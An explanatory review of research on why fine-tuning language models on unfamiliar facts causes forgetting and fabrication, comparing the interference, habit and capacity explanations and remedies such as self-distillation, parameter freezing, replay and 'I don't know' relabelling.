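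The habit explanation is that unfamiliar facts teach the model to answer without using its stored knowledge, so it gives groundless answers even to questions it could have answered properly. Gekhman and colleagues favour this view, which extends John Schulman's worry from 2023 to forgetting. A habit of always answering wouldn't be enough to explain the damage, because familiar examples also always include an answer and do little harm. If the habit explanation is right, unfamiliar facts should do about the same damage whatever names they contain.

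The capacity explanation is that a model's parameters can hold only so many facts, so new ones push out old ones. If this is right, the damage should affect all kinds of stored facts and grow with the number of new facts.

According to the interference explanation, a network stores many facts in the same parameters, so changing them to add one fact also changes its answers about subjects it represents in a similar way. Learning about a town with a city-like name should therefore damage the network's knowledge of real cities, while learning about something that resembles no city should not.

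### Invented towns and random codes

Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on facts about places that do not exist. Every fact answered the question "Which country is X located in?" The two main versions both paired each place with a randomly chosen real country and differed only in X. In one, the researchers split real place names into tokens and recombined the pieces, so that Bergamo and Pasadena produced Bergadena, and threw out any result that was a real place. In the other, X was a random code such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

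The researchers trained on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 of these facts. In every run the model learned all of them and still answered at least 90% of the familiar training questions correctly. Its accuracy on other real places, which it had known before, differed between runs. Invented names lowered that accuracy by several points even in the smaller sets, and by 39 points in the set of a million. Random codes lowered it by 0 to 4 points, however many there were.

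Changing the answers made little difference in another test with a million facts, where the researchers replaced the real countries with invented country names or random codes. Whichever kind of answer was used, scores fell by 38 to 41 points when the place names were invented and by about 4 points when they were random codes.

To test whether the degree of similarity matters, they made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of random code. They then compared the base model's internal representations of each kind of name with those of real cities. Each representation is a vector, or list of numbers. The table gives the average cosine similarity at the last layer, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. The last column shows the forgetting after training on 10,000 facts of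 each kind.

| Kind of place name | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Invented name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Invented name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The more a kind of name resembled real cities before training, the more forgetting it caused. The four kinds ranked in the same order of similarity at every layer except the earliest. Kaplan and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recognise cities from the vectors, and it ranked the four kinds in the same order in the last layers. The classifier's ranking was less reliable, because it fluctuated in the middle layers and one of two smaller repeat runs did not reproduce it.

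The researchers also measured how far training moved the representations of real places that were not in the training data. They defined this drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between each place name's vector at a middle layer before and after training. In the first epoch, while the model was learning the question format, drift rose to about 5% whether the training data used invented names or random codes. It then stayed near 5% with the codes but rose to about 11% with the invented names. Self-distillation, a training method that prevents most of the forgetting, also kept drift near 5%.

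### How much the experiment rules out

Limited capacity seems unlikely to cause ordinary forgetting. A model has to store the same number of country choices whether the questions use random codes or invented names, yet only the invented names did much harm. The answers also take up little space. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so the answers to a million questions take about a megabyte, and the model has 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment probably never approached the model's capacity, so it can't show what happens near that limit. But Gekhman and colleagues used training sets of only 6,142 facts, and their model still forgot some of what it knew.

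The evidence against the habit explanation is weaker. A random code looks nothing like a city's name, so a model could learn to answer without basis whenever it sees a code and still answer questions about Milan as it did before. The four-step series is ambiguous in the same way, because each piece of code in a name makes the question easier to distinguish from one about a real place. Kaplan and colleagues have good evidence against a habit that applies to every question, but a habit that applies only to ordinary-looking names would produce much the same results.

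Interference explains the drift somewhat more easily than a change in answering habits does, because a change in habits would not obviously require the representations of real cities to move. Checking which real places the model forgot would be a more direct test. If interference is the cause, the forgotten places should be the ones most similar to the invented names, and the wrong answers should tend to be the countries paired with those names. Kaplan and colleagues report only averages over all the places.

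### How a new fact could overwrite a similar one

Their theoretical account treats everything the network has stored as a single matrix, W, which works as an associative memory. Each subject x has a key k(x), the vector that represents it inside the network, and each possible answer y has a vector u(y) that the network uses to score it. If f(x) is the stored answer for x, then

W = Σ_x u(f(x)) k(x)ᵀ,

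where the sum runs over all stored subjects. The score of answer y for subject x is

s_y(x) = u(y)ᵀ W k(x),

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Multiplying W by Milan's key retrieves mostly the vector for Italy. It also retrieves a little of the answer for every other subject whose key overlaps with Milan's.

Suppose the model now trains on the false fact that Bergadena is in Greece. One training step with learning rate η changes the memory by

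ΔW = η [u(Greece) − ū] k(Bergadena)ᵀ.

Here ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probability that the model currently gives each answer for Bergadena. The step therefore adds Greece and subtracts whatever the model was predicting before. For Milan, the score of any answer y changes by

u(y)ᵀ ΔW k(Milan) = η ⟨u(y), u(Greece) − ū⟩ × ⟨k(Bergadena), k(Milan)⟩,

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the dot product of two vectors. The part containing the answers determines how hard the step pushes towards Greece. The overlap between the two keys, ⟨k(Bergadena), k(Milan)⟩, determines how much of that push reaches Milan.

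Suppose a model scores Italy 2 points above Greece as the country Milan is in, and learning about one new Greek town raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 1 point for that town. If each new town's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Milan's, learning three towns raises Greece by 2.1 points for Milan, and the model places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.05, causing the same error would take more than 40 towns.

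New towns are in many different countries, so their effects on Milan partly cancel out. What is left over behaves like the sum of many random pushes, and its typical size depends on S, the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan's key and the keys of all the new towns. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of losing a fact as

Pr(forget) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) ),

where m is the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning, d is the number of dimensions in the vectors, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should increase with the number of new facts and with their overlap, and decrease with the lead of the correct answer.

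The account explains why forgetting stops once the model has learned the new facts. As the model becomes certain that Bergadena is in Greece, ū approaches u(Greece) and the update shrinks to zero. The account also fits the finding that facts the model only partly knows are easier to lose, since these have smaller leads. But this doesn't favour interference in particular, because weakly held facts should be the easiest to lose under any of the explanations.

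The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed, but the measured drift shows that they move. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that no old fact has any of these answers, but the invented towns share a limited number of real countries. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic and use the formula only to predict which kinds of name cause more forgetting.

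The formula would predict the amount of forgetting poorly. If the similarities in the table are the overlaps, S is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45² ≈ 200,000 for a million random codes and at most 10,000 for 10,000 invented names. The formula therefore implies more forgetting from the codes, but they caused a loss of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Part of the 0.45 probably reflects features that are common to any name in that position and don't affect the answer. If so, the similarity scores rank the names correctly without measuring the overlap that causes the forgetting.

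### Answering from the question instead of the name

A model can also become unable to use a fact that it still stores. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) argues that fine-tuning on little-known facts teaches a model to pay less attention to the name in a question. Attention determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction. In the question "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?", the model needs the name to recall the particular fact, but it can make a plausible guess such as "actor" from the word "occupation" alone.

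They worked this out mathematically for a transformer with a single layer, where a question consists of only two tokens, a subject s and a question token p. The salience of a fact is the strength of the stored link between its subject and its answer a:

salience = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s),

where φ gives the vector for each token and W_V is the matrix that holds the stored associations. Each fine-tuning step shifts attention towards whichever token does more to predict the target. If the model knows the fact well, this is usually the subject. If the link is weak, the question token may be more useful, and then attention moves from the subject to the question token.

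The question token is the same for every question of that type, so the shift affects all subjects, including those the model knows well. It can make a fact unusable even if the associations in W_V do not change. This happens when attention to the subject falls below a threshold inversely proportional to the fact's salience, so weakly stored facts fail first.

This explanation is similar to the habit explanation but adds a mechanism. The model learns to guess based on the type of question, much as it would if it relied on a default answer distribution, and then guesses even on questions it could have answered.

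In a simulation, Ghosal and colleagues pretrained a model on artificial facts, some of which appeared far more often than others. Fine-tuning on the most common facts gave about 10% better accuracy on other questions than fine-tuning on the rarest ones. This gap existed even when the model could still recall every fact in the format used in pretraining, so it did not depend on the fine-tuning facts being new. The gap shrank when the researchers pretrained for longer or made the frequencies more equal.

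They then ran a controlled test on real facts with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They took questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and divided them by the subject's popularity on Wikipedia. One training set covered popular subjects such as the footballer Matty Blair, and the other covered obscure ones such as Patrick Edema. The test questions were of the same three types but had different answers, so a model that only repeated its training answers would get them all wrong.

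The model trained on popular subjects answered 44.5% of the questions correctly, and the one trained on obscure subjects answered 37.4%. They did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test subjects, and the difference came from the less popular ones. Training on obscure subjects therefore did not help even with other obscure subjects. The model trained on popular subjects also attended more to the name in the question, as the theory predicts.

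Both training sets had the same answers, so the answers can't explain this difference. An earlier paper with a very similar title, *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023), did find that the answers in the training set can have an effect. Fine-tuned models gave rare answers from the training set too often, and common answers missing from it not often enough. Kaplan and colleagues did not test for this, since they spread their invented places about evenly across the countries.

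The controlled test made guessing unusually easy, because every occupation question in training had the answer "actor" and the model could fit them all without using the name. But differences were of similar size in more varied data. Training on the better-known half of the questions beat training on the lesser-known half by about 6% on PopQA, the dataset behind the controlled test, and by 4% on EntityQuestions. On history questions from MMLU, the Llama model scored 61.4% after training on the half it found easier, 55.6% after training on the other half, and 58.8% after training on everything. On PopQA and EntityQuestions, a random half was almost as good as the better-known half, which agrees with the theory that training steps on familiar facts move attention back to the name.

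### Attention and wording in the invented biographies

Dang and colleagues found the same association in experiments with invented people. They measured Qwen2.5-1.5B's attention to the person's name as it produced the first token of the answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28. When a larger share of the facts of one type was unfamiliar, the model attended less to the name and did worse on that type. Attention and performance both declined faster when no familiar examples of the type remained.

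The reported decline in attention to names is measured against a model trained only on familiar facts. Training increased that model's attention to names, so part of the decline may be the absence of this increase. The comparison between the two Llama models has the same limitation.

To test whether reduced attention to names was a cause, Dang and colleagues penalized changes to the outputs of the attention layers while the model learned the unfamiliar facts. This greatly reduced the forgetting, both on the affected type and on real-world questions. But attention to names was lower with the penalty than without it on the unaffected types and on the real-world questions, even though accuracy on the real-world questions improved. The penalty also restricts how much the model can change overall, which could reduce forgetting without any special role for names.

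They also examined how the damage spreads from one task to another. They trained the model on reasoning tasks with unfamiliar facts, then tested it on rewritten versions of the same tasks. One original question was "Is the number of Darreus Hsiao's birth year an odd number?" One rewrite changed the meaning by replacing "odd" with "even". Another kept the meaning but used different words, asking whether the person's year of birth, "when considered as an integer", belongs to "the category of odd values".

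| Test question compared with the training question | Shared tokens | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the wording reduced the damage by about two thirds, but changing only the meaning had little effect. The bottom row is doubtful because it uses the other reasoning tasks about the same type of fact, and average accuracy on those tasks hardly changed in the detailed results of the main experiment. The figure may come from a separate set of runs. The doubt probably doesn't matter, because the contrast between the middle rows is so large.

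The result could support either mechanism. A shift of attention towards the words around a name should carry over to other questions that contain those words. Questions with similar wording probably have similar internal representations, so interference would spread between them too.

The original experiment with plain questions shows that similar names are not enough to cause the damage. All the invented people, known and unknown, had names from the same pool. When the researchers made the birth years unfamiliar, accuracy on the birth years of known people more than halved, but accuracy on their death years fell by only about 3 points, although these answers were also years. If interference caused the damage, the keys must represent the type of question as well as the name. Kaplan and colleagues could not have seen this, because their invented facts all used one question. The training data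 still contained familiar death years, which may also have protected the model's answers about death years.

### Small models forget while their attention stays the same

Zucchet and colleagues looked for changes in attention and found almost none. They pretrained their small model on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 to 16,000 new people. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The loss on the original people rose nearly to that of a model that predicts answers only from how common they are, although some correct answers survived.

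Further training was not harmful in itself. In another run, a model fine-tuned on people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining showed no such collapse, and its accuracy on these people rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

In a run with 4,000 new people, Zucchet and colleagues found that the model's attention to names remained remarkably stable as its accuracy fell, which suggests that it had not stopped attending to names. They then reproduced the main findings in a network with no attention, which had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and learned to match 8,192 random keys to 30 possible answers. When they trained this network on new pairs, it rapidly lost old ones, and only damage to its stored associations could explain the loss.

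Kaplan and colleagues' parameter-freezing results also suggest that the damage is in the stored associations. Training only the feed-forward layers, where much of a transformer's factual knowledge seems to be stored, caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. Changes in attention may still contribute, because training lower feed-forward layers can change how much attention a name receives even when the attention parameters are frozen.

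The small network also shows that capacity and interference are hard to separate, because limited capacity can cause forgetting through interference. The network's keys were random and not designed to resemble each other. But each key had only 64 dimensions, and thousands of vectors cannot all be at right angles in so small a space, so some overlapped by chance. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, d is the number of dimensions, and the same new facts do more damage when d is smaller. Large models have far more capacity, so resemblance between names should matter more in them than chance overlap.

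The model's overconfidence about unfamiliar people may make the early collapse worse. Zucchet and colleagues argue that training has to undo the model's confident wrong answers before it can add the right ones. This agrees with the update rule above, because when the model is confident in a wrong answer, ū is far from the correct answer's vector and each step changes the memory more.

Differences in training may explain why only some researchers found changes in attention. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned on additional biographies in the same style as those in pretraining, so the model had already learned to recall a fact from a name. Dang and colleagues, like Ghosal and colleagues, fine-tuned base models to answer questions. Those models still had to learn which words in a question to use, and their training examples could teach them to use the wrong ones.

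The length of training may also matter. Before a model has memorised the unfamiliar answers, the easiest way for it to lower its loss is to guess from the type of question, which requires no attention to the name. Dang and colleagues stopped most of their runs well before the model had memorised all the unfamiliar answers. A model that has memorised the locations of a million different towns must be using their names. Kaplan and colleagues trained until the model had memorised the new facts, and the forgetting they measured grew as it learned them.

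Neglect of names could therefore cause much of the early damage, especially when a whole type of question is unfamiliar, while interference could cause the damage that comes with memorisation. This is a conjecture, since no study has tracked both attention to names and the drift of stored representations from the start of fine-tuning to convergence. It also doesn't fit well with the early collapse in Zucchet and colleagues' model, where attention stayed stable.

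The results with random codes are also hard to explain with the simplest version of Ghosal and colleagues' theory. A code has no stored link to any country, so training on codes should shift attention away from the place name in every question of that form, including questions about Milan. Yet the codes caused hardly any forgetting. Familiar places in the training data may have counteracted the shift, but the runs with invented names also contained familiar places. A real network has many layers and can treat a code differently from a name, which the theory's one-layer model with a single question token cannot do.

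### Why would a founder's name be lost?

Interference between similar names less easily explains the smaller losses that Gekhman and colleagues found on question types absent from training, such as who founded a company or who performed a song.

Interference could still be the cause. Songs, companies and people often have names made of the same words, so their keys may overlap even when the questions differ. This overlap should be smaller than between two questions of the same type, which would explain the smaller effect. Different types of question can also have the same kind of answer. A model that learns the names of many obscure spouses becomes more likely to give those names as answers, and one of them could displace the name of a founder. It is less clear how learning that a town is in Hubbard County would displace a founder's name.

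If fine-tuning taught the model a general habit of guessing, or of neglecting names, it should also harm answers about other relations. To match the numbers, that habit would have to be weaker on questions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. Dang and colleagues found that the damage decreases as the wording becomes less similar, which might explain the weaker effect, since "Who founded X?" shares few words with "Where is X located?"

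The size of the effect therefore fits all of these accounts, so the published figures can't be used to choose between them, but the pattern of errors might help. If interference is the cause, the model should lose facts about the companies and songs whose representations are closest to those of the new subjects, whereas losses from a general habit should not depend on this similarity. Gekhman and colleagues report accuracy for the unseen relations but do not sort the lost facts by similarity.

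### Fabrication may still be a habit

Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, so their evidence against the habit explanation applies only to forgetting. They did not examine what the model says about real places it never knew, and a model could learn to guess about those without forgetting anything.

Experiments on default answers suggest that fine-tuning examples affect how a model answers unfamiliar questions. When Kang and colleagues moved the "I don't know" labels to different questions in 2024, the replies to unfamiliar questions changed, which interference between stored facts would not explain. Schulman's argument was also mainly about questions for which the model has no fact to look up. It may be right about fabrication even if interference causes most forgetting.

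The random codes offer a way to test whether a model guesses because it has forgotten facts or because it has learned to answer that way. A model trained on a million of them forgets little, so if it made more confident guesses about real but unfamiliar towns, it would have to have learned to do so.

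## Can a model learn new facts in fine-tuning without losing old ones?

A model can learn new facts and keep most of its old ones, at least in experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters. With the best method so far, self-distillation, a small model learned 93% of the new facts in its training data, while its accuracy on other facts it knew fell by about 2 points instead of 15.

Many developers only want the model to learn a task, such as giving short answers, and the unfamiliar facts are in the training data by accident. A simpler option for them is to train only part of the model.

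### Learning the task without the facts

Filtering out unfamiliar examples would also work, but developers would first have to find them. Freezing some of the model's parameters can avoid this step. When Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on their mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions but let only the attention layers change, the model learned almost none of the unfamiliar answers and forgot little.

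The model correctly answered 94.6% of the familiar training questions, so it had learned the task almost as well as a fully trained model (99.0%). On held-out familiar facts, its accuracy was 93.1%. Training the whole model on only familiar questions gave 95.8%, so filtering out unfamiliar questions is still slightly better for developers who can do it.

The paper contradicts itself on this method. It says in an appendix that training all of the attention parameters does not prevent forgetting, and that developers have to train only one part of them. But in the paper's results, training all of them preserved slightly more (93.1%) than training any one part (90.1 to 92.7%). The remark comes in a discussion of two larger models, for which the paper gives no freezing results, so it is unclear whether the method works as well for them.

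### Self-distillation

Freezing is no use to a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts, for example about a company's latest products. For this case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, an established method for training a network on new material without losing the old. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on the familiar questions for one epoch. It learns the answer format but no new facts.
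2. Save a frozen copy of this model, called the teacher.
3. Continue training the model, now called the student, on all the questions, and add a penalty when its output probabilities differ from the teacher's.

The loss is

L = L_task + λ L_distill,

where L_task is the usual cross-entropy on the target answers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is

L_distill = average over tokens of τ² KL( softmax(z_teacher/τ) ‖ softmax(z_student/τ) ).

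Here z is the set of scores a model gives to every possible next token, and softmax turns them into probabilities. KL is the divergence from the derivation of the best blind guess, and is zero when the two models agree. The temperature τ controls how much the unlikely tokens count. The researchers used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5. Setting τ to 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the penalty depends mostly on the most likely tokens.

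The two parts of the loss conflict on unfamiliar questions because the target is an answer that the teacher does not give. Suppose the answer is a single token and the teacher is certain of a wrong one. With these settings, the total loss is lowest when the student gives the new answer a probability of about 63% and the teacher's answer about 37%. The student counts as having learned the fact because the new answer is its most probable one. Ordinary fine-tuning would keep pushing the new answer's probability towards 100%. Stopping at a lower probability may be one reason why self-distillation does less damage to similar facts.

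After 50 epochs, the student had learned 93.4% of the unfamiliar answers, nearly as many as with ordinary fine-tuning (94.6%). Its accuracy on held-out familiar facts was 90.8%, about 2 points below the peak of 93%. With the same method, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B kept about 95% accuracy on these facts, compared with 85 to 86% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Self-distillation helped more with facts that the models only partly knew. On MaybeKnown questions, the smallest model scored about 58% with self-distillation and 43% without it, and the two larger models scored 62 to 65% with it and 45 to 49% without it. Self-distillation did not help with WeaklyKnown facts, on which the smallest model scored about 13% with it and 14% without it.

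The student learned new facts more slowly and did worst on the held-out ones when its teacher was the untouched base model, which had not yet learned the answer format. Teachers saved after the first epoch also protected old facts less well, and the later they were saved, the worse they did. A larger λ reduced forgetting, but the student needed many more epochs to learn the new facts.

These results may overstate how well the student learned the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested those facts with the same questions they used in training, so a student that correctly answered where Benedict is might still fail if the question were reworded.

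### Why limiting changes to the parameters works less well

Self-distillation restricts what the model outputs. Kaplan and colleagues compared it with methods that restrict the parameters instead, using the best setting they found for each:

| Method | Unfamiliar training facts learned | Accuracy on held-out familiar facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters towards zero | 90.9% | 80.4% |
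| A penalty for moving away from a saved copy of the parameters | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes most for parameters that seem important to old knowledge | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Making these penalties stronger did not solve the problem. A much stronger version of elastic weight consolidation raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones. The comparison is a little unfair to this method, which normally uses the old training data to work out which parameters matter. The researchers did not have the pretraining data, so they used a sample of the familiar questions instead.

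Their explanation follows from their account of interference between similar facts. A penalty on the parameters limits how much they change in total, but even a small change can do a lot of harm if it raises the score of "Greece" for every city-like name. A penalty on the outputs directly limits changes to those scores. It is applied only to the training questions, but it should also limit score changes for similar names outside the training data, because similar names share internal representations.

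Another experiment, with 10,000 invented place names, supports this explanation. The researchers applied the penalty to only 76 tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. When these were the teacher's most probable tokens, the model's accuracy on real places fell by about 3 points. With 76 random tokens it fell by about 10 points, the same as with no penalty. The protection therefore seems to come from keeping the model's preferences among the likely answers.

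### A test on ordinary instructions

Most fine-tuning data consists of instructions and longer replies, with facts mixed in, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated their run with each method on 15,000 Alpaca examples, again using Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They did not sort the examples by familiarity or adjust the self-distillation settings.

To measure forgetting, they had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out the examples that contained facts and turned these facts into short questions. They set some questions aside and tested the smaller model on the 229 of these that were HighlyKnown. Llama 3.3 70B also judged the quality of replies to 200 instructions by comparing them with reference replies.

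| Training | Replies preferred to the reference, after four epochs | Accuracy on known facts, after five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Both methods ended with higher factual accuracy than the base model, while ordinary fine-tuning ended slightly below it. But the test is small, and self-distillation's lead over ordinary fine-tuning is only 13 questions out of 229. The difference in reply quality between them is also within random variation, since the base model's score varied between 37.8% and 39.8% when the researchers repeated the test.

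Ordinary fine-tuning reached the highest factual accuracy of any run, 86.9%, after its third epoch, then lost 6.6 points in the fourth. Stopping after the third epoch would have protected these facts at least as well as self-distillation or freezing. But accuracy stayed fairly steady with those two methods, so the developer doesn't need a factual test to decide when to stop.

### Putting familiar facts last

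Dang and colleagues changed only the order of the training data, not the loss or the parameters. Their method, KnownPatch, puts a small number of familiar examples at the end of fine-tuning. A developer only has to find some clearly familiar examples, which is much easier than finding every unfamiliar one.

They tested it on their invented people in a deliberately bad case. All the training data before the final part was about unfamiliar people, and familiar examples made up only 5, 10 or 20% of the total. They compared this with training on the same kind of mixture in random order, and with training on familiar facts alone.

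Putting the familiar examples last gave better accuracy on known facts than shuffling them in, at all three percentages. With 5%, the model recovered much of the accuracy it otherwise lost. With 20%, it came very close to the model trained only on familiar facts, and did better than that model on real-world questions. Even when the final part of training left out one type of fact, such as birth years, accuracy on that type improved considerably. The method also helped on reasoning tasks, and the researchers report similar trends whether training lasted 1 epoch or 20.

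The familiar examples at the end included none of the tested facts, so they cannot have retaught the model those facts. The model must still have stored many of the facts it seemed to have lost, and the final examples helped it recall them. KnownPatch also restored the model's attention to the names in the questions, which fits this explanation.

Dang and colleagues report how well the model answers questions about old facts, but not how many questions about the new facts it still answers correctly after the final part of training. This omission matters to a developer who needs the new facts, because training on old facts could displace some of the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues did not include KnownPatch in their comparison, so it is also unclear how KnownPatch compares with self-distillation.

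### Replaying old data

Replay, an older remedy, mixes data from earlier training into the new data throughout. Zucchet and colleagues tried it while teaching their small model about 4,000 new people. They varied how likely each previously learned person was to appear in the training data, from twice as likely as each new person to 1/32 as likely.

Replay reduced the final loss of old knowledge and helped the model relearn what it had lost, but it did not prevent forgetting. The paper's main text says that replay partly reduced the sudden collapse at the start of fine-tuning, but a figure caption says that it did not.

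The amount of old data was also very large. There were 16 times as many old people as new ones, so old people made up about a third of the training biographies even at the lowest setting, and 94% when each old person was as likely to appear as each new one. Few developers would accept such a ratio, and most do not have the pretraining data of the model they are using.

Replay could also draw on all the people the researchers asked about in the test, so the model could have restudied the facts it was tested on. A developer can replay only a small sample of what a large model knows, which may not protect the rest. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, half of the training questions were familiar, and the model still forgot many other facts.

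### Training in stages

In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) combined replay with the finding that MaybeKnown examples are the best to train on. They hoped that as a model got better at using what it half knew, it would also come to know facts it had not trained on, which developers could then safely add to the training data.

They sorted about 169,000 short factual questions with SliCK and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B with LoRA on the MaybeKnown ones. Then they sorted all the questions again and, in a second stage, trained on every question that was now MaybeKnown. Some of these had been less familiar, and others were once HighlyKnown facts that the model had partly forgotten. In each epoch, they also replayed a random 20% of the questions that were now HighlyKnown.

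After the first stage, 10,439 questions had moved from WeaklyKnown or Unknown to a higher category. About half of these moves could be due to chance, because 5,285 questions moved up when the researchers sorted them twice with the same untrained model.

The second stage raised accuracy on test questions only slightly, from 33.0% to 33.8% for Qwen2 and from 39.2% to 39.6% for Llama 3 8B. Qwen2's accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions rose from 85.0% to 86.9%, so the second stage did reverse some forgetting. Replay contributed little to this, since accuracy reached 86.6% without it. A further round of sorting and training brought no improvement.

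The method mostly strengthened facts that the model already partly knew. The number of HighlyKnown training questions grew from 34,426 to 53,691 over the two stages, but the number that were WeaklyKnown or Unknown fell only from 97,841 to 97,185. The method therefore does little to help a developer who needs the model to learn a particular set of new facts. Self-distillation, which came two years later, was much better at teaching new facts, although it was tested on different models and data.

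### Fabrication remains untested

All of these methods aim to reduce forgetting. None of the four papers measures whether they change what a model says when it is asked about something it never knew:

- Kaplan and colleagues tested held-out facts from the three Known categories but no held-out Unknown ones.
- Dang and colleagues tested only facts that the model knew before fine-tuning, including in their real-world questions.
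- Zucchet and colleagues examined answers about people the model had never met, but during pretraining and not after replay.
- Li and colleagues did include Unknown test questions, and their model got about 2% of them right. They do not report whether the other answers were confident guesses.

Self-distillation and freezing may well leave fabrication unchanged, or even encourage it. In self-distillation, the teacher was trained only to give specific answers to questions it could answer, never to say "I don't know". It will therefore probably guess at unfamiliar questions, and the penalty keeps the student's behavior close to the teacher's.

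When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned almost none of the unfamiliar answers. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a model in this situation falls back on a blind guess. The unfamiliar targets were all specific names, so the guess would also be a name. The model could therefore invent a county for Benedict even if it remembered nearly everything it knew before fine-tuning.

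## What happens when unfamiliar questions are given the answer "I don't know"?

Fine-tuning a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions makes it fabricate much less and seems to reduce forgetting. But the model also declines some questions it could have answered. In the most carefully controlled test, it lost about one right answer for every five wrong ones it avoided. The loss was much larger in other tests, and one model declined almost every question in an unfamiliar format.

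For short factual answers, relabelling has four steps:

1. Ask the base model every training question, preferably several times.
2. Choose a cut-off, such as at least one right answer in ten.
3. Replace the target with "I don't know" for every question below the cut-off, and keep the other targets.
4. Fine-tune the base model on the result.

Models know different facts, so a developer has to repeat the probing for each base model, which is expensive. A large model trained on a small model's labels would learn to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer. Leo Gao similarly warned in 2021 that a model can learn to imitate its demonstrator's ignorance.

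### The price of relabelling

Gekhman and colleagues tested relabelling on their set of half Known and half Unknown questions by changing every Unknown target to "I don't know" and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. The last two columns below show their results converted to shares of all test questions.

| Targets of Unknown examples | Training ended at | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
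|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | Early stopping | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Original answers | Convergence | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" | Convergence | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

The rise in accuracy from 43.0% to 61.8% makes relabelling look better than it is, because the relabelled model chooses which questions to answer. At early stopping, relabelling cost 6.7 points of right answers and removed 34.6 points of wrong ones. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and "I don't know" earns nothing. The two models then score the same when

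43.0 − 57.0*c* = 36.3 − 22.4*c*,

which gives *c* = 6.7/34.6 ≈ 0.19. Relabelling is therefore better whenever a wrong answer costs more than about a fifth of what a right one is worth. At convergence, the break-even cost is only about a ninth, because the model with the original targets has got worse.

The relabelled model's right answers also fell between early stopping and convergence, by 1.9 points compared with 4.2 points for the model trained on the original targets. Its wrong answers fell too, so on balance the lost answers became refusals, and its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%. A likely reason for the smaller loss is that the relabelled model learns one reply for thousands of questions, whereas the original targets require thousands of new associations that can interfere with old ones.

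This experiment used one mixture and one model. The results are not broken down by category, so they do not show how many of the remaining wrong answers came from forgetting and how many from fabrication. But the model must have declined some questions it could answer, because it declined 41% of the test questions and only about 36% of the whole dataset is Unknown.

Dropping the unfamiliar examples is simpler than relabelling them and avoids most of the forgetting. But a model trained only on questions with answers is never trained to decline, so it will still guess when asked where Benedict is. Dropping the examples barely changed accuracy at early stopping, so relabelling breaks even at about the same penalty, roughly a fifth, whether it is compared with dropping them or with keeping their original targets.

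### Where to put the cut-off

Researchers have used very different cut-offs for counting a question as known. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B Chat each question ten times and counted it as known only if all ten answers were right. Gekhman and colleagues required only one right answer in 170. A stricter cut-off gives more questions the answer "I don't know", and Cheng and colleagues found that the model then refuses more often.

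The right cut-off depends on the cost of a wrong answer. By the same break-even rule as for rewards, a model with a probability *p* of being right should decline when *c* is above *p*/(1 − *p*). The accuracies that Gekhman and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on the natural mixture, at early stopping, give the following break-even costs:

| Category | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Declining is better if a wrong answer costs more than |
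|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.0% | 49 right answers |
| MaybeKnown | 67.6% | 2.1 right answers |
| WeaklyKnown | 14.1% | 0.16 of a right answer |
| Unknown | 1.8% | 0.02 of a right answer |

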